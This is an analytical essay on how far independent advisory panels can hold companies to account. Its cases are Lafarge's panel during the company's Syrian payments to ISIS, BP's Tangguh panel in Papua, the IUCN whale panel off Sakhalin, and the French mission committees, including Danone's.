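In October 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in a New York federal court to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations. They admitted to a revenue-sharing agreement with ISIS and agreed to pay $778 million in fines and forfeiture (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*). The conspiracy lasted from August 2013 to October 2014. According to court papers cited in KUOW's *French cement giant pleads guilty to ISIS payments*, the payments were meant to protect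 employees, keep the plant open and gain an advantage over competitors. Executives negotiated through intermediaries and tried to get ISIS to leave Lafarge's name off the documents, WJCT News (2022) reported.

On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight former employees of financing terrorism. It found that the company had paid €5.59 million to armed groups. The Insider's *Парижский суд признал изготовителя цемента Lafarge виновным в финансировании ИГИЛ*, a Russian-language article based on Reuters, reports that this included more than €800,000 for safe passage through checkpoints and about €1.6 million for raw materials from quarries under ISIS control. The court sentenced Lafont to six years in prison and Christian Herrault, a former deputy managing director, to five. Lawyers for both men said they would appeal. The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, which Pulse Nigeria's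 *Global cement company found guilty of financing ISIS and other militant groups* (2026) describes as the maximum for the offence.

In a statement after the American plea, Lafarge blamed the executives involved, saying they had flagrantly violated its code of conduct. The French judge, however, said that Lafarge itself had chosen to keep operating in Syria, and that the decision to make "security payments" dated from a meeting in September 2012, according to Anadolu's *دادگاه پاریس، شرکت «لافارژ» را به اتهام «تامین مالی گروه تروریستی»* (2026).

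### What the panel published at the time

The panel was active throughout this period. McIntosh was still a member in September 2012 but left in March 2013, before the months covered by the American plea. On 16 November 2013, three months into the plea period, McIntosh (2013) wrote in *An Open Letter to Bruno Lafont, CEO of Lafarge, Paris* that the members were due to hold their full yearly meeting with the executives that week. He praised Lafont warmly and said he had seen senior staff "jump and take action" when the panel raised issues. Nothing in his letter suggests that he knew about the payments, but it shows how favourable an impression a critic can form over nine years of meetings with a company's leaders.

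Lafarge (2014) published its report on 2013 in the spring, while the payments were still going on. The report includes a statement signed by nine members of the panel, which does not mention Syria. The members asked for a franker account of the company's dilemmas and more information on how it prevented corruption and fraud. They also remained concerned about conflicts with a substantial minority of the communities around its sites.

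These requests are weak evidence that the members suspected anything, even if they look pointed in hindsight. The members had asked for more about dilemmas in the report on 2004 too. After the French verdict, McIntosh wrote that he remembered the panel discussing the risks to Lafarge's reputation from businesses it had taken over, but in relation to risks other than war. His memory covers only the years before he left.

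Elsewhere in the 2013 report, Lafarge said it had tightened its rules on contracts with intermediaries. The head of each country's business had to approve all such contracts, and the group's general counsel and an executive vice president also had to sign the larger ones. Lafarge also reported that a French anti-corruption agency's survey had rated it "best-in-class". A reader could not tell from this whether managers in Syria were following the rules.

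Lafarge's *2014 Sustainability Report* (2015) says that operations in north-western Syria had stopped in September because of the situation there. It also says that no corruption cases or human rights breaches were reported in 2014. In their comment on the report, the panel members welcomed the company's commitment to human rights and asked for more informed commentary on the issues that had come up and how it had resolved them. They again asked it to be more specific about its dilemmas.

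The published statements do not show whether anyone told the members how the Syrian plant kept operating, or whether any member asked. They therefore cannot support the claim that the panel knew about the payments or ignored a warning.

### Whether more access would have helped

In an earlier case, as the panel's opinion on the 2008 report was going to press, Lafarge told the members that the EU had fined it for anti-competitive practices. They added a sentence saying that they had seen no detailed information and could not express an opinion. At the meeting in November 2009, senior executives, including the finance director, briefed them and answered their questions. McIntosh felt out of his depth, but Rose and Karina Litvack of F&C knew enough to press the executives, and the panel noted the steps that Lafarge was taking to tighten its procedures. The members could discuss a problem seriously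 with executives once they knew about it, but they learned of this one from the company, after the fine.

A right to inspect documents would probably not have exposed the Syrian payments. According to the court papers, executives hid the Syrian dealings from Lafarge's external auditors, who had far more access to its accounts than any panel. Even with the auditors' access, part-time outsiders could easily have missed them too.

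The panel might have had a better chance if it had talked to people at the plant. In 2016 former Syrian employees joined Sherpa, a French anti-corruption group, in filing a criminal complaint against Lafarge. Anna Kiefer of Sherpa credited the eventual conviction to the judicial investigation and to the journalists who had exposed the company. The panel had two labour representatives, one for European employees and one for a worldwide federation of unions. It is unclear whether workers at Jalabiyeh had any way to reach either. Private contact with the panel could also have put the workers in danger, because the plant was in a war zone.

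Sherpa's *Lafarge in Syria* (2017) goes further, arguing that the case showed the failure of "soft law", meaning standards without legal force. Sherpa was a party to the case and was campaigning for binding duties on parent companies. Its argument is convincing where executives are concealing a crime, because a voluntary panel cannot compel them to talk, but less so for the other work such panels do, like pressing for better reporting on mercury.

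Lafarge merged with its Swiss rival Holcim in 2015, and the new group kept using outside panels. The one for its 2017 report was called a report review panel (LafargeHolcim, 2018), and its members included Sheila Khama, who had signed the Lafarge panel's statement on 2013.

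## Panels for a single project: BP in Papua and Sakhalin Energy

Members of Lafarge's panel met the company's executives every year but saw only a few of its plants. A panel that follows a single project can learn much more about it. BP set up such a panel in 2002 for Tangguh, its natural gas project in Papua, the Indonesian part of New Guinea. In 2006 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) convened another for an oil and gas project off the Russian island of Sakhalin, where a small group of gray whales feeds. The Sakhalin project's lenders had made independent advice on the whales a condition of their loans. Neither panel had a statutory right to documents.

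### BP's panel at Tangguh

BP liquefies natural gas for shipping at Tangguh, on Bintuni Bay in Papua. Papua has a separatist movement, and Indonesia restricts travel there with permits, so few outsiders can see firsthand how the project affects people nearby.

BP's chief executive appointed the first panel, chaired by George Mitchell, a former majority leader of the US Senate. The other members were Lord Hannay, a retired British diplomat; Sabam Siagian, a former Indonesian ambassador; and Herman Saud, a Papuan clergyman. In its *Third Report on Tangguh LNG Project*, the Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel described its task as giving senior decision-makers external advice on the non-commercial aspects of the project.

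BP paid for the panel but gave it its own fund and secretariat. A panel that has to ask managers to approve each trip will find it harder to look into matters those managers would rather avoid. Because the panel had its own secretariat, members also did not depend on BP's staff to arrange meetings or draft reports. BP still decided how long the panel would last.

A new panel took over in 2011 under Tom Daschle, another former Senate majority leader. It included Augustinus Rumansara, a Papuan who had chaired the Asian Development Bank's compliance review panel. The Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel's *Report on Operations and Tangguh Expansion Project* (2017) says that BP gave members all the information they requested. That is far more access than Nike's or Lafarge's panel had. But this is the members' own account, and they could only request information they had reason to think existed.

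In September 2017 the members visited Bintuni Bay, two Papuan cities and Jakarta. Besides BP's managers, they talked to villagers from both shores of the bay, Papuan workers at the plant, campaigners, human rights advocates, police and army commanders, and ministers. They compared BP's conduct with international norms, including the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, and with its obligations under the project's environmental and social impact statement, but did not audit its compliance with Indonesian law. The panel therefore had most of the rights needed for assurance, although its task was to advise.

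Tangguh's lenders had a separate panel of experts, who reviewed safety, the environment, resettlement and social programmes each year. BP's panel concentrated on security, human rights, government and local politics. BP published the panel's reports unedited, with its own replies, and panel members discussed them at open meetings in Jakarta, London and Washington. Mitchell's panel reported about once a year, but Daschle's had produced only four full reports by the end of 2017.

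### A complaint about housing, from 2008 to 2017

The unequal treatment of villages shows how slowly a problem could be answered and resolved after the panel reported it. The Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel's *Sixth Report on the Tangguh LNG Project* (2008) found that residents of the villages affected by resettlement were benefiting from the project, and that their neighbours had noticed. BP replied publicly that it shared the panel's concern about discontent in some villages over the benefits that others enjoyed, and about migrants arriving from elsewhere. It welcomed the panel's conclusion that most affected Papuans still supported the project.

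BP's 2014 impact statement for an expansion of the plant committed the company to a housing programme on the north shore of the bay, and the panel discussed the programme in its December 2015 report. When members returned in September 2017, the programme was ready to begin, but the provincial and local governments were still arguing about it. Villagers were also waiting for reliable electricity. BP had built a generating unit at Tangguh that could supply them, but the state electricity company had delayed the connection.

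The Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel reported jealousy between people on the two shores and warned that some were losing patience. Just before it published, it learned that the head of the local government had agreed to let the housing programme go ahead. Construction had still not started, nine years after BP accepted that there was a problem.

The panel did not hold BP solely responsible, and members noted that many villagers understood that the company could not deliver these programmes alone. BP's 2008 reply appears to have been sincere, but agreeing with a panel's diagnosis commits a company to very little. It is also unclear whether the panel brought about the housing commitment, which BP made in a document that the Indonesian government had to approve.

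### Security and jobs

BP's handling of security fits the panel's advice better. While BP was still developing the gas field, the panel warned it against relying on Indonesia's military and called security "the most difficult and sensitive issue for BP", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oil giant gets Indonesia warning*. BP later adopted a scheme called Integrated Community Based Security, along with joint field guidelines for security, which it extended in 2009. In 2017 the panel praised the scheme's continued success and called nearby villagers' trust one of Tangguh's greatest security assets.

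By then the risks had changed. The expansion could bring 10,000 or more temporary workers to the site over three years, and the panel warned that some of the firms employing them might not share BP's standards on security and safety. It recommended better training for private guards, tighter control of the perimeter, and changes to contracts that did not meet BP's standards. It also asked BP to avoid measures that would damage villagers' trust.

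The panel may have influenced BP, but this sequence does not prove it, because BP may have wanted to keep the army at a distance anyway. BP made such claims easier to check in its 2006 reply to the panel's fourth report, which included an appendix listing the key recommendations it had pledged to fulfil in 2005 and what it had done about each. Readers could compare BP's promises with its actions a year later, which was impossible with Nike's general reply to its committee.

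The panel found in 2017 that relations with Papuan workers were excellent, but it still listed the recruitment and promotion of Papuans among the long-running issues that BP had not resolved. In 2025 BP said that Papuans made up more than 70% of the workforce operating the plant's three production lines. The company's own figure does not show how many Papuans held senior posts.

### Papuan critics of the panel

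Before BP gave Tangguh its final approval, a group of Papuan and international critics wrote the company a letter, which the campaign group Down to Earth published. They welcomed BP's renewed commitment to its human rights obligations but complained of inadequate progress on those commitments, poor transparency and a failure to acknowledge the wider situation in Papua. They wanted BP to withhold approval until it had made significant progress, and warned that the panel's credibility as an instrument of "assurance" was at stake.

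The Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel was more optimistic in its *Fourth Report on Tangguh LNG Project* (2006). It acknowledged uncertainty, tension and some unrealistic expectations among the people most affected, but saw a growing consensus. Both accounts could be true, because local people can come to accept a gas plant while human rights in the wider region remain poor. The critics' worry about credibility was still reasonable. BP cites the panel's "close scrutiny" when it describes its social programmes, so the panel's reputation was useful to the company whatever its members wrote.

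Papuans did not choose the panel's members either, and this may have affected its advice on compensation. Local tribes claimed compensation under customary law for wells drilled on their land. By 2017 the government had accepted responsibility for paying, but disagreement at national level was holding up the payments, and some people wanted BP to contribute. The panel regarded such claims as the government's responsibility and told BP to resist any request to take part in cash transfers to tribal leaders, even if the request came from the government. A member answerable to the tribes might well have disagreed, or at least asked the panel to publish the tribes' case alongside its own.

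### The whales and the lenders

Sakhalin Energy, whose owners came to include Shell and the Russian company Gazprom, wanted to expand its oil and gas project in the early 2000s. In 2004 it planned to build a platform near the whales' feeding ground and run an undersea pipeline through it. Scientists thought at the time that these whales were the remnant of a separate, critically endangered population. In 2007 there were only about 120 of them, including 25 to 35 females able to breed, according to Scoop's *Concern over impact of noise on whales*.

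Sakhalin Energy needed loans from public and private banks. Campaigners argued that lending to the project might breach the banks' own environmental standards, and took an inflatable whale to bank headquarters in London and Switzerland. With its financing in doubt, the company asked IUCN to convene an Independent Scientific Review Panel. The panel met four times between September 2004 and January 2005 and recommended moving the pipeline. The company rerouted it around the feeding ground, at considerable expense.

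This is the strongest example so far of outsiders influencing a company's decision. They gave specific advice against the company's plan, and the company then switched to a more expensive one. *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel* (Reeves, Donovan and Weller, 2022) calls this perhaps the most tangible achievement of the whole process. Randall Reeves had chaired the review, so he was judging his own work, but IUCN's *Independent Evaluation of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP)* (2018), written by outside consultants, also attributes the new route to the review.

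The scientists gave a reason for moving the pipeline, and the company's need for money made them hard to ignore. It also helped that the company had not yet laid the pipe. The decision to move it came before the permanent whale panel, which IUCN set up in October 2006, partly because the earlier review had recommended one. People still often credit the panel, and the 2018 consultants list the pipeline among its achievements in their summary.

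### How a third party and the lenders changed the incentives

IUCN, a union of governments and conservation organisations, convened the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel, ran its meetings and had the job of protecting its independence. Sakhalin Energy paid IUCN for this work. The panel had eight to 12 scientists at a time, none with a recent direct relationship with any company operating off Sakhalin. The scientists alone were responsible for the panel's reports and recommendations.

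In 2018 all ten panel members were specialists in whales and related subjects, such as underwater sound. They did not represent stakeholders. Campaign groups, lenders, Russian officials and other scientists could attend the panel's formal meetings as observers and raise concerns, but they had no part in deciding its recommendations. Consultants for IUCN noted that the panel had never set itself up to involve stakeholders or resolve conflicts, although it had brought opponents into the same room.

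The lenders set their conditions in an environmental and social action plan that formed part of the loan agreement. Sakhalin Energy had to fund the panel, keep it informed of offshore activities, and show it any proposed change to the company's plans for protecting whales. The company also had to carry out all "reasonable" recommendations that complied with Russian law. If it rejected a recommendation, it had to explain why, and IUCN published the explanation. The company could not close the panel until it and the lenders agreed that the panel was no longer appropriate.

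Sakhalin Energy's panel had protections that an ordinary corporate panel lacks. Ford could stop convening its committee whenever it liked, but Sakhalin Energy would have had to explain such a decision to its creditors. Ignoring a recommendation also carried a financial risk, because the banks' representatives attended the panel's meetings and their technical consultants monitored the company. IUCN appointed the panel's members, so the company could not fill the seats with friendly experts, and a scientist who wanted to stay on the panel did not have to please the company directly.

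The arrangement had weaknesses. The word "reasonable" was open to dispute, and no panel member had experience in the oil industry, so the panel depended on Sakhalin Energy to say whether its advice was practical. Observers thought the lenders could settle such disputes, but the lenders rarely if ever did.

The company also controlled the panel's budget. It rose until 2010 but was back at its 2006 level by 2018, and the panel went from two full meetings a year to one. Until 2012 Sakhalin Energy could recover the costs under its production-sharing agreement with the Russian state. After that, its shareholders reportedly pressed it to spend less. The company gave the 2018 evaluators figures for its spending on whales, but withdrew permission to publish them after reading a draft. Neither the panel nor the lenders regularly reviewed the budget, so the company could weaken the panel without formally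 breaking its promise to support it.

IUCN had its own interests as well. Turner (2014) pointed out in *Evaluation of the Western Grey Whale Advisory Panel* that the loan agreements required independent advice but not IUCN's services. A convener that a company pays and can replace has some reason to keep that company happy. Relations between IUCN's staff and the panel broke down in 2013 and 2014, partly over members' contracts, and people questioned whether IUCN was impartial. The full panel did not meet between May 2013 and September 2014. IUCN then moved responsibility for the panel from its marine programme to its business programme, and relations improved.

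### Disputes over data

The panel had trouble getting information throughout its life. In 2008 members complained that inadequate data had made them question whether the process was serving its purpose. The data improved for a time, but in 2015 the company was so late with information that IUCN replaced a formal meeting with an informal one. Going ahead with the formal meeting would have produced recommendations that the scientists could not properly support.

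Much of the problem came from a research programme that Sakhalin Energy ran jointly with Exxon Neftegas, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil that operated a neighbouring project. Sakhalin Energy needed Exxon's consent to share the results. Panel members sometimes received conclusions without the underlying data or an explanation of the analysis. They received the acoustic data for 2016 one day before their November 2017 meeting, too late to draw any conclusions about noise. Some people involved suspected that Sakhalin Energy was using the joint programme as an excuse. The evaluators could not see why the company had not prioritised renegotiating the terms with Exxon.

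The International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, offered to manage a single database of photographs and genetic records of the whales. According to Reeves and colleagues, Exxon did not agree. One company's promise of access is therefore less useful when a partner can block the sharing of data.

### How to count influence

The whale panel left a much better record of its influence than Lafarge's panel, where the main evidence was what executives said about themselves. IUCN kept a public list of the whale panel's recommendations, with the company's responses and the status of each. Panel members decided whether the company had carried out their advice satisfactorily. Even so, success rates calculated from the list can differ widely.

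By 2018 the panel and its predecessors had issued 595 recommendations, including 144 from before the panel's first meeting. They addressed 453 to Sakhalin Energy and the rest to others, such as IUCN. The evaluators counted 302 as implemented or resolved satisfactorily, though some still needed regular tracking. Another 104 had been rejected or had become irrelevant before the company carried them out satisfactorily, and 27 were still open. The evaluators do not explain what happened to the other 162, though later advice may have replaced many of them.

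| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, as a share of all recommendations | 302 of 595 | 51% |
| Implemented, leaving out open and unexplained ones | 302 of 406 | 74% |
| No longer open, whatever the outcome | 568 of 595 | 95% |

IUCN used a figure near the top of this range. In 2016 Stewart Maginnis, who headed the IUCN group that oversaw the panel, said that 90% of its 539 recommendations "had been implemented, superseded or were no longer applicable", Inter Press Service reported. *Science-based evidence steers industry action on whale conservation*, a case study on the conservation website PANORAMA, shortens this to "implemented or superseded". This sounds more successful because it omits the recommendations that no longer applied.

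The difference matters because a company can make advice irrelevant by waiting. If scientists recommend a precaution for a summer survey and the company does the survey without it, the recommendation no longer applies in autumn. The 2018 figures group such a case with rejections, but it counts toward the 90% figure.

A better count would record separately, for each recommendation, whether the company accepted it, whether someone other than the company found that it had been carried out, and whether it changed a choice the company would otherwise have made.

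#### Accepted but not carried out

In 2018 Sakhalin Energy was preparing a seismic survey, in which ships fire air guns and use the echoes to map rock beneath the seabed. The noise can disturb or injure whales. The company had agreed with the panel on a protection plan that relied on underwater microphones to measure the sound. Shortly before the survey, a Russian ministry refused a permit for the monitoring.

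Panel members held an urgent call and asked the company and IUCN to make every effort to get the monitoring done. Sakhalin Energy answered that it had no other way to get permission and offered extra precautions instead. The panel's co-chairs replied that the company could not fully implement the plan without the microphones. Some people blamed Russian military interests for the refusal, while others doubted that the company had tried hard enough to reverse it. A count of accepted advice would include this case as a success even though the advice was not fully carried out.

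#### Carried out, but perhaps planned anyway

For the same survey, the panel recommended an exclusion zone of one kilometre, which meant stopping the air guns when a whale came that close. A larger zone gives more protection to each whale near the ship, but the more frequent stops prolong the survey into the period when more whales have arrived to feed. Scientists and company staff agreed on one kilometre in a working group before the panel formally recommended it. Russian regulators also approved it.

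This was probably good advice, and a panel and a company working together can find solutions that neither would reach alone. But joint work also raises the acceptance rate almost automatically, because the company is accepting recommendations it helped to write. Readers cannot tell from the count whether Sakhalin Energy would have chosen a similar distance without the panel.

#### A changed choice

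The pipeline is a clear example because the company's original route is on record. The panel's influence on plans for a third platform is less certain. The 2018 evaluators credit the panel with advising against the platform, but Inter Press Service reports that it took another fierce campaign by environmental groups in 2011 to persuade Sakhalin Energy not to start building. The panel's advice may have strengthened the campaign, but nobody can say how much each contributed to the outcome.

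The evaluators did not sort the 302 implemented recommendations in this way. Many concerned photographs of whales, data formats and research methods, where the company had little reason to resist. Probably far fewer changed an important choice, but those could still justify the panel's cost if one of them changed a decision about a pipeline.

### Advice the company refused

Sakhalin Energy refused some of the panel's requests on the most serious risks. In April 2007 the panel asked the company to adopt strict limits on construction noise and to act when the noise exceeded them. The company replied that it was "not technically feasible to implement the proposed criteria", according to Scoop.

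Sakhalin Energy and Exxon both planned seismic surveys in the feeding area for the 2015 season. The panel advised Sakhalin Energy to postpone its survey until 2016, but the company went ahead. The two companies had agreed to take turns so that noise would not fill the whole area at once. Taking turns pushed Sakhalin Energy's survey later into the season, when more whales had probably arrived, and the company did some of the work at night. It also struggled to find enough qualified people to watch for whales.

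The panel made its 2015 and 2018 appeals in special public statements, which it used when its normal recommendations seemed inadequate. The totals may therefore miss some of the most important refusals. IUCN's evaluators warned that one rejected recommendation with a major effect on the whales could outweigh several minor ones the company carried out.

A high rate can also hide the problems the panel never managed to tackle. From 2015 to 2017 the panel issued 45 recommendations, including 19 about noise and three about oil spills. It had no specialist in preventing spills, although the evaluators thought a large spill could be the highest risk to the whales. Scientists had been asking for more research on the whales' food since 2005. Sakhalin Energy said it did not operate in important feeding areas and already knew enough, but most of the other people the evaluators consulted did not find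 this compelling.

### Exxon as a comparison

Exxon started its project at about the same time but did not need public financing, so no lender could require it to join the panel. It chose to rely on internal or contracted experts instead. Exxon is the closest thing to a comparison group in any of the cases so far, and the evaluators used it to estimate what the panel had achieved.

The evidence for the panel's effect is mixed. In 2015 Exxon used an exclusion zone of 500 metres, while Sakhalin Energy used two kilometres. But Russian regulators had imposed the two-kilometre zone. Sakhalin Energy had intended to use one kilometre, the distance the panel's work supported, so one could credit the panel with only half a kilometre of the 1.5-kilometre difference.

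The companies differed more clearly over outside review. In 2016 Exxon built a pier in a lagoon beside the feeding area without submitting its protection plan to the panel. The panel publicly expressed "extreme concern", but this had no visible effect on the construction. Sakhalin Energy would have had to show the panel a comparable plan.

Exxon had some exposure to the panel's work, however. It sent observers to meetings from 2013, and one interviewee told the evaluators that Exxon had modelled its 2015 precautions on those Sakhalin Energy had used in 2010. Those had drawn on Exxon's own work in 2001. Such borrowing would make the comparison understate the panel's effect. Because the comparison covers only two companies, working in different places, it can suggest an effect but not measure it.

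### What environmental groups thought

Environmental groups that attended the meetings generally valued the panel, and some cited it as a model, but they were also more sceptical than most. When the evaluators asked people to rate the information the panel received, the average score was 7.6 out of 10, while environmental groups gave it 5.7. Only 46 people answered the survey, six of them from these groups, so the gap is only suggestive. Some people also objected that the panel was an expensive way to protect whales, saying that independent Russian researchers produced more useful science for less money.

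A deeper objection is that the panel helped the project go ahead. The evaluators accepted that the whales would have been best off with no drilling near their feeding ground, and that the panel had reassured lenders and weakened public opposition. They replied that Russia was determined to exploit the oil and gas, so another company would probably have developed the field later without such a panel. That seems likely, though nobody can test it. Their reply would be weaker for a project that could not have gone ahead without outside approval.

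The number of whales feeding off Sakhalin and nearby Kamchatka grew by around 5% a year from 1995 to 2020, reaching between 220 and 270. The increase began before the panel existed, and the evaluators found wide agreement that nobody could say how much of it, if any, was due to the panel.

### How the whale panel ended

As of 2018, Sakhalin Energy expected to repay its loans by 2021, and many of the evaluators' interviewees predicted that it would then stop funding the panel. Panel members rated their confidence that the company would keep up its best practices after 2021 at an average of only 3.8 out of 10. The evaluators judged that closing the panel was the worst option and recommended exploring a successor that would cover the whales' whole range. IUCN (2019) welcomed their findings.

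The panel held its last meeting in November 2021. It closed at the end of March 2022, when IUCN's contract with Sakhalin Energy expired, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Shell and Exxon announced that month that they were withdrawing from Russia. The war would have made the panel's work very difficult, but the panel's funding had been in doubt for years, because the lenders had leverage over Sakhalin Energy only until it repaid its debt. When the panel closed, the company was planning another seismic survey for that summer.

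By the end, the panel and its predecessors had made 639 recommendations. IUCN's searchable database of them no longer works, but IUCN (2024) gives a sample of the recommendations, taken from two 2005 reports.

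## Panels with a legal right to documents: French mission committees

The whale panel off Sakhalin got its information under a loan agreement, and the lenders had leverage only while the debt lasted. French law gives mission committees a right to documents that does not depend on a lender. The PACTE law of May 2019 created the *société à mission* (mission-driven company). An ordinary commercial company can use this title if it writes social and environmental aims into its shareholder-approved articles of association and sets up a mission committee to monitor them.

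The status is voluntary, but a company that adopts it accepts a committee with stronger formal rights than the panels at Nike, Lafarge or BP had. It also accepts a second check by an outside verifier.

### What the committee may check and see

Article L210-10 of the Commercial Code, which French Business Law gives in English, sets out the conditions. The articles of association must state the company's purpose (its *raison d'être*) and at least one social or environmental aim. They must also provide for a mission committee that is separate from the company's governing bodies and includes at least one employee. Only this committee monitors the mission, and it may carry out any check it considers appropriate. The company must give it any document it needs to monitor the mission. Each year the committee presents a report, attached to the management report, to the shareholders' meeting that approves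 the accounts.

If the paper maker from the first section committed in its articles of association to restoring the river below its mills, its mission committee could ask for the discharge records, visit a mill, compare its findings with managers' claims, and report to the shareholders. The committee would have full assurance rights, while few of the earlier panels had even some of them.

The committee decides which checks are appropriate, but it can demand only documents that the monitoring requires, and the article does not specify who decides which documents those are. The paper maker's managers might hand over the discharge records but refuse the investment budget, even though the budget would show whether they meant to fix the problem. A similar difficulty arose at Sakhalin over which recommendations were "reasonable".

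Article L210-10 also does not specify who appoints the members, how long they serve, or whether they have a budget for their checks, all of which terms of reference would normally cover. A committee of busy people with no staff may never use its right to inspect a mill. Companies mostly appoint members for one or two years, according to the minutes of a working group at Orée (2026), a French association concerned with business and the environment. A company that dislikes a critical member can therefore wait a few months and choose someone else.

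The most important omission is a duty to respond. The company must give its mission committee documents, but it need not say whether it accepts the committee's findings. By contrast, Sakhalin Energy had to explain every refusal to the whale panel, and BP published replies to its Tangguh panel, though both panels had a weaker legal claim to evidence than a mission committee has.

Under article L210-12, a company with fewer than 50 permanent employees can replace the mission committee with a single mission officer. Dubost, a rapporteur for the bill in the National Assembly, proposed this wording in *Amendement no 1061*. The officer can be an employee of the company, who may then have to report critically on their own boss.

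### The second check

A mission-driven company must also have an independent third-party body verify that it is carrying out its aims. A decree in the Journal officiel (2020) requires the company to choose a verifier accredited by the French accreditation committee. Management chooses the verifier unless the company's articles set a different rule. The first check is due within 18 months of the company registering its status, or within 24 months if it has fewer than 50 employees. Later checks normally follow at least every two years.

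According to LégiFiscal, a French tax and law website, the verifier can see any document it considers useful, including the committee's annual report, and can carry out checks on site. It then writes a reasoned opinion on whether the company is respecting its aims. If the company has missed an aim, or the verifier cannot reach a conclusion, the opinion must give the reasons. The company publishes the opinion and attaches it to the committee's report.

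This check covers the company's conduct, which the assurance of a sustainability report does not. A verifier who found that the paper maker was still polluting the river would have to ask whether the company was respecting its aim of restoring it, even if its report had been honest. But the check covers only the aims the company has set for itself.

Pairing a committee with a verifier makes sense. The verifier has a method and trained staff, and can establish, for example, whether a company planted the trees it promised. Committee members can ask whether planting trees was a sensible way to restore the river, and they also meet in years when the verifier does not come. But management usually picks both, so the verifier protects readers against the committee's lack of time or skill more than against a company that wants an easy review.

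In a study of 50 mission-driven companies, the accounting firm KPMG (2023) found that 56% of the reports did not contain the verifier's opinion. Some of these companies may have had a legitimate reason, since the check does not take place every year, but KPMG said the duty to publish the opinion was still too rarely respected. It also found the committee's own report hard to identify, because companies often merged it into a broader "mission report".

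That merger creates a problem of editorial control. If the company's communications staff and the committee share one document, readers can't tell which of them wrote a favourable sentence. The law does little to prevent this, because it doesn't specify what the committee's report must contain. *Le rapport de mission* (2023), a note by Utopies, the consultancy that had run Lafarge's panel, points out this gap and treats it as room for companies to design the report as they like. As a result, outsiders may also find that two committees' reports have almost nothing in common.

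### Losing the title

According to French Business Law's *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code*, the public prosecutor or any interested person can go to court if a company fails to meet one of the legal conditions or the verifier concludes that it is not respecting one of its aims. The judge can order the company to remove the words "société à mission" from all its documents and electronic media, and can add a financial penalty to make it comply.

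If a mission committee reports that the company has abandoned an aim but the verifier disagrees, nobody can use the committee's finding alone to have the title removed. An earlier version of the sanction, in Dubost and Lescure's *Amendement no 2422*, would have allowed a court order when the committee had neglected its monitoring for two financial years in a row. The final law is stricter on companies, because under the earlier text a company could have failed completely at its mission and kept the title as long as its committee kept monitoring.

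A company that refuses to hand over documents might also be taken to court. Access is one of the conditions in article L210-10, so a committee member could argue that a company withholding a necessary document no longer meets those conditions. But the sanction in L210-11 is the loss of the title, which does not itself give the committee the document.

As of October 2026, there is no widely known case of a French court ordering a company to drop the title, though such rulings can easily go unnoticed. There is good reason to expect few cases, because an interested person who wins gets no compensation under this article, only the removal of the title from the company's letterhead and website. A company that expects an adverse opinion can also amend its articles of association and give up the status first.

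*Les sociétés à mission* (Desbarats, 2021) discusses the status as a virtuous label. The sanction suits a label better than a binding promise. The threat of it matters most to companies that advertise their mission to customers or recruits. It also gives companies a reason to write vague aims, because a verifier is more likely to find a breach of a precise aim.

### Danone adopts a mission

The best-known test of the law began on 26 June 2020, when the food company Danone became the first listed company to adopt the status. More than 99% of the votes at its annual meeting supported the change, according to *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone to become the first listed ‘Entreprise à Mission’* (2020), a notice from the business association WBCSD. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had broken a taboo.

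Danone's four aims cover healthier products and diets, the planet's resources, employees' influence on the company's decisions, and inclusive growth. Danone says in *Our Société à Mission status* that it breaks each aim down into operational objectives with annual milestones. This lets a verifier check aims that would otherwise be too general to assess, such as preserving "the planet's resources".

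The company announced the committee's ten members at the same meeting. Eight were outside experts, including Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and Sharan Burrow, the general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Rose Marcario, who had just left as chief executive of the clothing company Patagonia, was the first chair. The other two members were Emna Lahmer, an employee, and Guido Barilla, an independent director of Danone since 2008.

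By December 2025 the committee had seven members. Lamy, now the chair, and three others remained from the original ten. Lise Kingo, a newer member, also sits on Danone's board and chairs its committee on corporate social responsibility. Article L210-10 requires the mission committee to be separate from the governing bodies but does not ban shared members. Such an overlap is useful because a director knows what the board is planning and can take the committee's concerns straight to the people who vote. But it also means that Kingo helps to assess the results of policies that her board committee oversees.

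Danone's page describes the committee's members as independent experts, which is fair for most of them but not for the director and the employee among them. The page also quotes another member, Hiromichi Mizuno, praising the company's mission as a "significant and bold experiment". An auditor would normally avoid appearing in a client's publicity like this.

The committee publishes a report every year and presents it to the shareholders. Danone says that an independent third party verifies the report at least every two years. But the law requires the verifier to examine how the company carries out its aims, and the report is only part of the evidence.

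### The removal of Emmanuel Faber

Within months of the vote, the investment fund Artisan Partners and the activist investor Bluebell Capital pressed Danone to replace Faber, and favoured Gilles Schnepp, a new board member, as chairman, ESM Magazine reported. On 1 March 2021 Danone announced a compromise in which Faber would step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman, with Schnepp as one of two vice-chairs (Danone, 2021). Faber's critics publicly rejected this because they thought it left him with too much power, according to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021).

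Two weeks later, less than nine months after the shareholders' vote, the board removed Faber and made Schnepp chairman. Danone said in English that the board had decided Faber would "step down", but in French that the board had ended his functions. The board said it still believed in combining high economic performance with Danone's model as a purpose-driven company, but did not mention the mission committee.

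The committee had no legal power to stop any of this, because Article L210-10 gives it no vote on who leads the company and no right to delay a board decision. Danone described the committee's task as reviewing and challenging the company's roadmap and progress on subjects such as health, water and packaging. The committee released its first report that spring, when the leadership had already changed or was about to.

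The committee could have examined how the change affected the four aims. If the new managers had proposed cutting the budget for regenerative agriculture, the committee could have asked for the plans, compared them with the milestones and warned shareholders at the annual meeting, but it could not have restored the money. The committee's report is also yearly, while a board can reverse its own compromise in a fortnight. A committee may speak out sooner, but the law does not require the company to publish or answer its warning.

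A mission committee probably shouldn't decide who runs a company. Investors may want to replace a chief executive because the company is performing badly, and a leader who cares about the mission can still manage it poorly. A committee that could veto the appointment would also share responsibility for the company's results, which would make it harder for its members to judge those results. The more serious weakness is that the board didn't have to ask the committee how a change of leadership might affect the aims, although it could easily have done so before it voted.

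#### Whether the mission survived

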